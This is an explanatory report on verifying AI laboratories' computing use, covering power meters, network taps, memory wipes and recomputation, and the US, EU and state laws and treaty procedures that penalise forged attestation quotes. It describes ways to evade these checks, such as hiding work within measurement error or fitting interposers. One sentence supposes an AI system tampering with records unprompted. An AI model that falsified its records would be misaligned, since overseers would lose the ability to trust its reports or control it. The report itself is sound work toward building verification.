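Measurements of the whole machine, such as its power draw, could show that chips were busier than the records suggest. A power meter does not read the laboratory's code or data, and it measures the combined power of every virtual machine on a server. It can confirm that a chip is switched off, but telling one kind of work from another is harder. Training and answering questions usually draw power in different patterns, though Scher and Thiergart point out that a state could accept training 20% more slowly to make the patterns alike. They suggest letting an inspector read the code once while measuring the power, and then comparing later readings with that baseline.

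Precision is the bigger obstacle. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets a target of estimating computation from power to within 10% on NVIDIA's H100 chips. An error of that size in the same direction across 10,000 chips could hide the work of 1,000, which would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days. Random errors would hide less because they partly cancel out over many servers. Power readings may therefore reveal a large hidden operation, but they are unlikely to reveal one that takes 1% of capacity.

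Network limits make some hidden work impractical rather than detecting it. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates called gradients, which are far larger than the text of a question and answer. Scher and Thiergart propose pods of about 128 chips with fast internal connections and a very slow external one, so several pods could not train a model together efficiently. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code. The restriction would also hamper permitted work that transfers more data, such as making videos.

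This method suits high thresholds better than low ones. By Gloria Z's figures, 128 chips could reach 10²⁴ operations in about 90 days without help from another pod, but would need about 25 years to reach 10²⁶. For the lower threshold, the relying party would have to combine the limit with other evidence. A pod that spent 90 days on hidden training would draw a lot of power while sending out few answers. To hide this, the laboratory would have to invent answers that survived recomputation or claim that another permitted job had used the power.

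A relying party could check a chip's memory by timing its response to a quick calculation that needs the declared model's weights. If the laboratory had replaced that model with another, the chip would have to fetch the weights from elsewhere and would answer late. Cankaya puts a read from a server's own memory at about 0.1 microseconds and a fetch from another server at one to two microseconds. Even a perfect test would show only that the declared model was present, and a second model could be in the remaining memory.

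A memory wipe addresses the remaining memory. In Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*, the engineering company describes filling all of a machine's memory with values that leave no room for anything else. The machine calculates each value from earlier ones:

L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(pₖ)),

where n is a location and p₁ to pₖ are the locations it depends on. The relying party then asks for values from random locations and sets a deadline. A machine that had kept a hidden model would be missing some values and would have to recalculate them. If it can do q hashes before the deadline and needs at least γ to rebuild a value, it fails whenever q < γ. Amodo Design assumed a deadline of one thousandth of a second, in which its processor could do 40,900 hashes, and set γ at 65,536.

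A wipe could destroy the progress of hidden training, although it would not reveal that the training had happened. If the parties wiped the machines every week, 100 hidden chips could do at most 6 × 10²² operations between wipes, or 6% of the threshold. To continue training, the laboratory would have to bring a saved copy back through the tapped cable. The wipe must fill all the machines at the same moment, or the laboratory could move the model from one to another.

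Amodo Design estimates that wiping one tray of NVIDIA's GB200 system would take 43 minutes, or about 0.4% of a week. But this estimate leaves out the disks, where a laboratory could save its progress, and wiping them too could take more than 24 hours. A practical scheme would probably have to keep the disks outside the pod, where anything the chips read from them would cross the tap.

These methods apply only to chips that the relying party knows about, so they don't cover a secret data centre, which has no tap, meter or registry. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory would prevent secret data centres more reliably than searching for hidden buildings, partly because a laboratory could spread a training run over many small sites.

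### What engineers have built

Most of the components exist in some form, but nobody has yet shown that they work together against a laboratory trying to cheat.

| Component | Built or tested | Not yet shown |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial taps record traffic on stock exchanges | A tap that sends only hashes and resists attack by a state |
| Removing hidden signals from traffic | Researchers built a version on a programmable switch | A version in fixed circuits, without software |
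| Exact recomputation | Software reproduces the calculations of one small model | Efficient operation at scale and resistance to deliberate deception |
| Isolated computers that must agree | Related prototypes in computing and nuclear inspection | The complete arrangement for AI records |
| Memory wipes | A full trial on a Raspberry Pi and speed tests on NVIDIA H200 hardware | A wipe of a large AI system, including its disks |
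| Locating data by response time | Tests with probes close to the memory | Telling one server's memory from another's over a network |
| Compute accounting | Methods for parts of the calculation | A reliable limit on hidden work in a large data centre |

Recording network traffic is the most mature part. Cankaya cites the Frankfurt stock exchange, whose operator used 60 devices to capture and timestamp trading traffic. But an exchange recording its own traffic has little reason to defeat the devices. For the isolated computers, he cites CIVET, a system that analyses secret measurements of nuclear warheads and gives inspectors only a go or no-go answer. CIVET does one narrow job on simple hardware, whereas the AI version would have to re-run large models.

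On the Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, Amodo Design's wipe overwrote more than 1,900 megabytes of the 2 gigabytes of memory, as well as an attached disk. The company extrapolated the 43-minute figure for the GB200 from tests on other hardware, and published it after correcting an error in its first calculation. Amodo expects to get the memory it cannot wipe below one gigabyte. A gigabyte can hold a model of about half a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

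Attack testing has hardly begun. According to Lucid Computing, Amodo Design found in a status report that nobody had started such tests on recomputation, and that work on installing taps securely was not on track. Lucid Computing is now preparing an 18-month trial on two servers with eight H100 chips each, at a government-funded research institute. The institute will choose the attacks without showing the company its plan, and the results will be public even if the system fails. The attacks will include falsified power readings and hidden network routes.

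Sixteen chips are too few to show whether the method would find 1% of the work in a data centre of 10,000 chips, and Lucid Computing acknowledges that scaling up is an unsolved problem. The first version will also keep statistics about network traffic instead of the traffic itself, so it will not test Cankaya's method of recomputing jobs from tapped data. The company intends to develop recomputation separately and let attackers try to defeat it on its partners' research clusters.

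## Legal penalties and treaty rules against tampering

A laboratory that expects to be caught may still cheat if the penalty is smaller than the gain. Legislators wrote most of the relevant laws for paper records, hacked computers or published safety reports, so whether a law covers a forged attestation quote depends on its exact wording.

### US federal offences

Section 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to lie knowingly and wilfully about a material fact in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. It covers false documents as well as false statements, and the maximum sentence is five years in most cases. If the laboratory has to send its million workload records to a federal regulator, a forged quote and a record that understates a job's computation should both count as false documents.

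Leaving a job out of the records is harder to prosecute, because courts generally ask whether the accused had a duty to disclose it. A regulator can remove this doubt by requiring the laboratory to sign a statement that its records are complete, which an omission would make false.

Whether a lie is an offence also depends on who receives it. A laboratory that deceives a Chinese inspectorate has not necessarily deceived the US government, so a treaty partner would want American law to require the laboratory to file the same records with a US agency.

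Section 1519 sets a penalty of up to 20 years in prison for anyone who falsifies, hides or destroys a record to obstruct a federal matter, even one that has not started yet. If the laboratory trained a prohibited model in March and mislabelled the job because it expected a federal inspection in June, it could have committed the offence in March. The section also covers any "tangible object". In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court limited this phrase to objects that people use to record or preserve information, which excluded the undersized fish that a captain had thrown overboard. A server or a disk should still qualify.

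The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, section 1030 of the same title, may not cover a laboratory that breaks into a TEE on its own server. The Act punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access, and the laboratory usually owns the server. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a number plate for money had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to use the database and his motive did not matter. By the same reasoning, a technician who fits an interposer on the laboratory's instructions has authorisation.

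A prosecutor could reply that a TEE exists to lock the owner out of part of its own machine, so an owner who breaks in has entered an off-limits area. The Court left open whether a contract, as well as a technical barrier, can put part of a computer off limits. But permission to use a computer ordinarily comes from its owner, so a case against the owner as an intruder would be hard to win. The Act fits much better if the laboratory attacks a cloud company's server, or a computer that the relying party has installed in the laboratory's building. If the relying party owned the verification servers, it would therefore have legal protection as well as technical control.

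### The EU AI Act

Under Article 91 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may demand any information it needs to assess whether a company that provides general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, complies with the Act. The company's lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains fully responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model directly, with access that can include source code.

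Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, the Commission may fine a provider for supplying misleading information or withholding access. The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and negligence is easier to prove than a deliberate lie. A forged attestation quote in reply to an Article 91 request would plainly be misleading information. However, Article 101 covers only model providers, so it would not apply to a separate company that ran the data centre and left jobs out of its logs.

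Under the EU AI Act, a company that misleads a national authority or a certification body faces a lower fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, according to *Chapter XII*, a guide to the penalties by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the detailed procedure for evaluations, came into force on 10 August 2026. The Commission can ask for access to a model's weights and hosting infrastructure, up to the level of access the provider's own employees have. Providers may not impose technical constraints that materially impede an evaluation. The Commission can also require a provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which would help keep confidential tests hidden from the provider.

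The regulation requires a qualified electronic signature on documents and treats a document as not received if the Commission cannot verify the signature. This protects against impostors but not against a quote signed with a stolen attestation key. A provider's signature on the covering document still makes the company answerable for the contents.

The Commission can reopen a case it closed on the basis of misleading information. But it generally has only five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct, or from the day continuing conduct stops, rather than from the day someone discovers the deception. A request for information restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten, not counting time spent in court. If the laboratory forges a single quote in 2026 and nobody suspects anything until better software rechecks it in 2032, the Commission can no longer fine the company for it. The general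 time limit for federal crimes in the United States is also five years.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier with First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids developers of the largest models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Those developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead anyone about whether they follow it. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable under the circumstances.

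The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. An earlier version would have allowed $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis of the amendments. The penalty clause applies only to developers above the revenue limit, so a smaller developer could break the rule on false statements without facing this fine.

SB 53 would not necessarily cover the laboratory's hidden run, which used 3 × 10²⁴ operations, because the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶. A false record of that run would break the law only if it misled someone about a larger model or about the laboratory's framework. The laboratory would be easier to penalise if its framework promised honest records of every training run, because failing to follow the framework is itself a violation.

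New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that both contain similar bans on misleading statements. Illinois also requires an independent annual audit from 2028. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the other two states have no equivalent requirement.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires that the auditor receive all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. It bans misleading statements about the framework regardless of who hears them, so the ban should cover lies to an auditor. The developer may not make payment depend on the result, but it still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat under the old rules. It can also forbid the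 auditor to take notes or copies. An auditor without notes or copies could not later show that a record had changed, unless the developer allowed the auditor to keep a hash of it.

As first proposed in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits, while the state's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) suggests that a company's proper use of AI for compliance work could itself count as evidence of compliance. Such legal benefits give companies more to gain from a false verdict, so a law that grants them should withdraw them if the underlying records turn out to be false.

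President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 that covers internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit (2026), in *'Robust Internal Control'*, reports that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. If a company advertised its compliance while forging its audit results, the Federal Trade Commission might still pursue it under consumer law for deception.

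| Rule | Relevant conduct | In force | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Code, section 1001 | Wilful lies in a federal matter | Yes | 5 years in prison in most cases |
| US Code, section 1519 | Falsifying or destroying records to obstruct a federal matter | Yes | 20 years in prison |
| US Code, section 1030 | Unauthorised access to a computer | Yes | For a first offence, typically 5 years for fraud and 10 for serious intentional damage |
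| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Misleading the Commission or withholding access to a model | 2 August 2026 | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Misleading statements about catastrophic risk or the safety framework | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
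| White House accord | Breaking voluntary commitments | Signed 29 September 2026 | None |

Only the states' attorneys general can enforce the three state laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A relying party that received a false verdict could not sue under any of them.

### When a penalty is large enough

The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell introduced the idea of a covert adversary in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. In their model, a security system can leave cheating possible as long as honest parties have at least a fixed chance of catching it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* concludes from this that, in practice, the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught has to exceed the expected gain from cheating.

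Detection is not enough if nobody can show who was responsible. Let p be the chance that the relying party detects the tampering, a the chance that it can then hold the laboratory responsible, L the laboratory's loss if it does, and G the gain from cheating. The penalty deters the laboratory if

p·a·L > G.

Suppose a false verdict is worth €100 million to a company, which keeps that gain even if it is caught and risks only the maximum fine under Article 101. The necessary combined chance, p·a, is then €100 million divided by the fine.

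| Annual turnover | Maximum fine | Combined chance needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| €300 million | €15 million | Impossible with the fine alone |
| €5 billion | €150 million | Above 67% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | Above 17% |
| €100 billion | €3 billion | Above 3% |

Under the 3% rule, the maximum fine exceeds €15 million only when turnover is above €500 million, and it reaches €100 million only when turnover is about €3.3 billion. Below that turnover, a company's gain would exceed the fine even if it were certain to be fined. The Commission must also consider proportionality, so it may impose less than the maximum. If it imposed a tenth of the maximum on the company with €20 billion in turnover, the €60 million fine would be smaller than the €100 million gain.

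Taking away the gain would help a good deal. If the company loses G as well as L when it is held responsible, it expects to gain nothing from cheating when

p·a = G / (G + L).

For the company with €300 million in turnover, this is 100/115, or 87%, which is possible but still a very high chance to rely on. Article 101 itself provides for fines and does not mention confiscation.

Under section 3571 of Title 18, a US federal court can fine a convicted company up to twice its gain, so the fine can deter a company of any size if the combined chance of detection and conviction is above 50%. State penalties depend on how a court counts violations. A single $1 million fine would do little to deter a company that gained $100 million. But if a laboratory sent 52 weekly false statements and an Illinois court treated each as a separate violation, the maximum would be $1 million for the first and $3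 million for each of the other 51, or $154 million in total.

A company may fear other losses more than the fine. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures that keep a model off the EU market even before it opens formal proceedings. If losing that market would cost the company with €300 million in turnover €200 million on top of the €15 million fine, a combined chance above 47% would deter it. The people who do the tampering also have reason to hesitate, since an engineer who fits an interposer may receive only an ordinary salary but could face up to 20 years in prison under section 1519.

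Difficulty proving who was responsible can weaken the deterrent in all of these calculations. If the relying party would detect a forgery half the time, and could prove who did it in a third of those cases, the chance of doing both is one in six. For the company with €20 billion in turnover, even the maximum fine would then mean an expected loss of €100 million, no more than its gain.

### Deciding who caused a mismatch

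A mismatch between a record and its hash does not show what caused it. *A system overview* lists three possible causes, which are a covert attempt to cheat, a cosmic ray that flipped one bit in memory, and software that mishandled an unusual case. An outsider might also have broken into the laboratory, or a supplier might have delivered a tampered memory module. The relying party could also have caused the fault to get a closer look at the laboratory's secrets.

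A failed check can be weak evidence of cheating. Suppose one laboratory in 20 cheats, and a round of checks flags 95% of the cheats but also 26% of the honest laboratories. (These are the rates for 300 checks when 1% of a cheat's records are false and 0.1% of honest records fail by accident.) Among 1,000 laboratories, the checks would flag about 48 cheats and 247 honest laboratories, so only 16% of those flagged would be cheating. A regulator would mostly punish accidents if it fined every flagged laboratory, but it would deter nobody if it accepted every innocent explanation. *A system overview* cites the mistaken claims about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq as an example of the danger of escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

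A forged quote with a valid signature proves that someone had a working key, but not who. The laboratory can say that a hacker stole the key, and researchers have shown that such thefts are possible. The hardware, the building's entry records and the laboratory's signature on the submission would help to test that explanation.

An AI system might also have tampered with the records without any person asking it to. SB 53 addresses a similar case by requiring developers to report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls. This requirement applies only if the deception happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A false log entry might not meet that standard.

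### Duties that are easier to prove

Proving fraud under sections 1001 and 1519 requires proving what people knew or intended. Emails might show this, but a state or a careful company can avoid writing them. The EU's negligence standard requires less proof and might apply to a company that left its verification servers unguarded and blamed an outsider for the tampering.

An agreement can avoid much of the difficulty of proving deliberate tampering by adding duties that apply regardless of intent. For example, the laboratory would have to preserve every committed record and any server involved in a mismatch, report a fault or broken seal within 24 hours, and let inspectors return within a week. An inspector can check fairly easily whether the server is still there. If the laboratory had wiped the disk, the relying party could penalise it without proving what the disk had held.

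The penalty for destroying evidence must be large enough that a laboratory doesn't gain by destroying it. Suppose that handing over the records carries a 50% chance of a €600 million fine, an expected loss of €300 million. If wiping them ended the case with a fine of only €15 million, a dishonest laboratory would wipe them. Article 101 avoids this by setting the same maximum fine for failing to supply a requested document as for supplying a misleading one.

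SB 53 is weaker here. Developers who redact a published document must keep the full version for five years, but the penalty clause does not list failing to keep it. The duty also covers only the redacted material, so it does not cover workload records.

Existing reporting duties leave a similar gap. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. But California and Illinois define these incidents in terms of deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and deceptive models. A cut seal or an unexplained restart of a verification server would not normally qualify, although it might be the only visible sign of tampering.

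Strict duties can be unfair to honest laboratories, because disks fail. Keeping two encrypted copies of each record with different parties would make accidental loss much less likely. The agreement could also waive the penalty for a first fault that the laboratory reports promptly, and increase it for a fault that inspectors discover. Frequent reports of failed disks, such as one every month, would still justify a closer inspection.

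### Contracts, whistle-blowers and outside testers

The state laws do not let a deceived relying party sue, so a company or private auditor relying on a laboratory needs a contract with it. The laboratory can promise that its records are complete, that it will run only approved firmware, and that nobody will open a verification server without notice. If a record turns out to be false, the relying party has to prove that the laboratory broke its promise, but usually does not have to prove intent. A treaty partner could include the same terms in an agreement with a foreign company, although it might struggle to enforce them in that company's home courts.

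The parties can also agree in advance on the damages for a breach, but courts in England and the United States may refuse to enforce a sum out of proportion to the interest it protects. A deposit held by a third party would be quicker to collect, but it may have to be very large. If the company with €300 million in turnover had a 50% chance of being held responsible, its loss would have to exceed €200 million to deter it. After the €15 million fine, the deposit would have to cover €185 million, more than half its yearly turnover. Reducing the gain from tampering may be more practical, for example by forbidding the company to release a model until the inspection is complete.

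People inside the laboratory may know about tampering that no instrument detects. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes confidential channels and whistle-blower protections in Illinois too.

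California's special whistle-blower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier draft included contractors, but legislators removed them. A contractor who maintained the servers might be the first to see an interposer, but would have no protection under these rules. Employees in other roles might still be able to rely on the state's general whistle-blower law.

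The protection also covers only reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to deal with the problem. It does not cover reports to a private auditor or a foreign inspectorate. Under a treaty, an employee who reported tampering to the other side might even face prosecution for revealing state secrets. The parties would need to agree on a confidential international channel and change their own laws to protect people who used it.

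Outside researchers found most of the hardware flaws that a cheating laboratory could use, so the rules should let them continue. Researchers who attack servers they have bought are fairly safe under section 1030, for the same reason that the laboratory is. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under that section for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop a company from suing, and a software licence may forbid testing. An agreement could include a promise not to sue researchers who work on copies of the verification system and report flaws to both sides.

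Publishing every flaw could help a laboratory that wants to cheat. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) proposes that testers agree on the threats in advance, disclose their funding, and have others repeat their results. A panel that both sides trust would handle the most sensitive tests, keeping the methods secret and releasing only the conclusions and their uncertainty. This would make it harder for a state to exploit a flaw or for opponents of an agreement to exaggerate one.

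### When the inspected party is a state

Domestic penalties are useful against a laboratory that cheats without its government's knowledge. They are much less useful if the government ordered the cheating, because it also employs the prosecutors. *A system overview* plans for this case by assuming that a state and all its companies may be working together.

No international court could simply fine the United States or China for a forged attestation quote. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if they have accepted its jurisdiction. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions, but either country can veto them. Even a referral against a weaker state may achieve little. In April 1993 the IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council for failing to comply with its safeguards agreement. In May the Council passed a resolution calling on the country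 to honour its obligations but imposed no sanctions.

The parties therefore have to settle the consequences themselves before anyone cheats. In Daley's example, the United States and China declare their large training runs to each other under a treaty. They would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences would be, and a joint technical body would compare records of chip use with other evidence.

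Forging an attestation quote should be a breach in its own right. Otherwise the accusing state would also have to prove what the forgery was hiding. Bans on concealment in arms control treaties are a precedent. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found seven such bans. All seven were in treaties between two parties, so a treaty with many members would have to adapt them.

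*A system overview* recommends that, after a mismatch, the parties follow a procedure that reveals more at each step until they can attribute the problem to error or malice. They could start by repeating the check on the isolated computers. If the record failed again, the laboratory would supply more details of the job inside the same protected environment. Inspectors would then examine the servers under managed access, which lets them see the equipment in question while the operator covers unrelated secrets. If the cause were still unclear, a joint panel would report its findings to both governments.

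The procedure has to be quick. A hidden run on 1% of a 10,000-chip data centre might need only 116 days, so a six-month investigation could end after the model was trained. Daley warns that detecting a run after its developers have trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Each step therefore needs a deadline, and the parties could agree to stop the disputed chips while the panel works.

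Someone also has to start the procedure, and according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, states have historically not used their right to demand a special inspection when the suspected violator had a powerful ally. They recommend automatic triggers based on unusual computing activity, so that no government has to make the accusation. But at the false-alarm rates above, sending inspectors after a single failed check would mean inspecting about a quarter of honest laboratories. A sensible rule might be to repeat the check automatically and send inspectors only after a second or third failure.

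The inspected state will also worry about spying, since each step lets its rival see more. A rival that could trigger inspections by causing faults would have a reason to do so. The treaty could limit how many inspections each side may demand in a year, but the limit would be a political choice as much as a technical one. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Other disagreements remained, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed such inspections.

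If the panel finds deliberate tampering, the injured state can withdraw benefits in stages. Daley suggests closer inspection or suspending access to each other's markets. The last resort is Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a state suspend or end a two-party treaty after a material breach by the other side. A state that benefits from the treaty may be reluctant to go that far over one forged attestation quote, and a rival that knows this has less to fear from the threat. Smaller penalties are more credible because the injured state loses less by imposing them.
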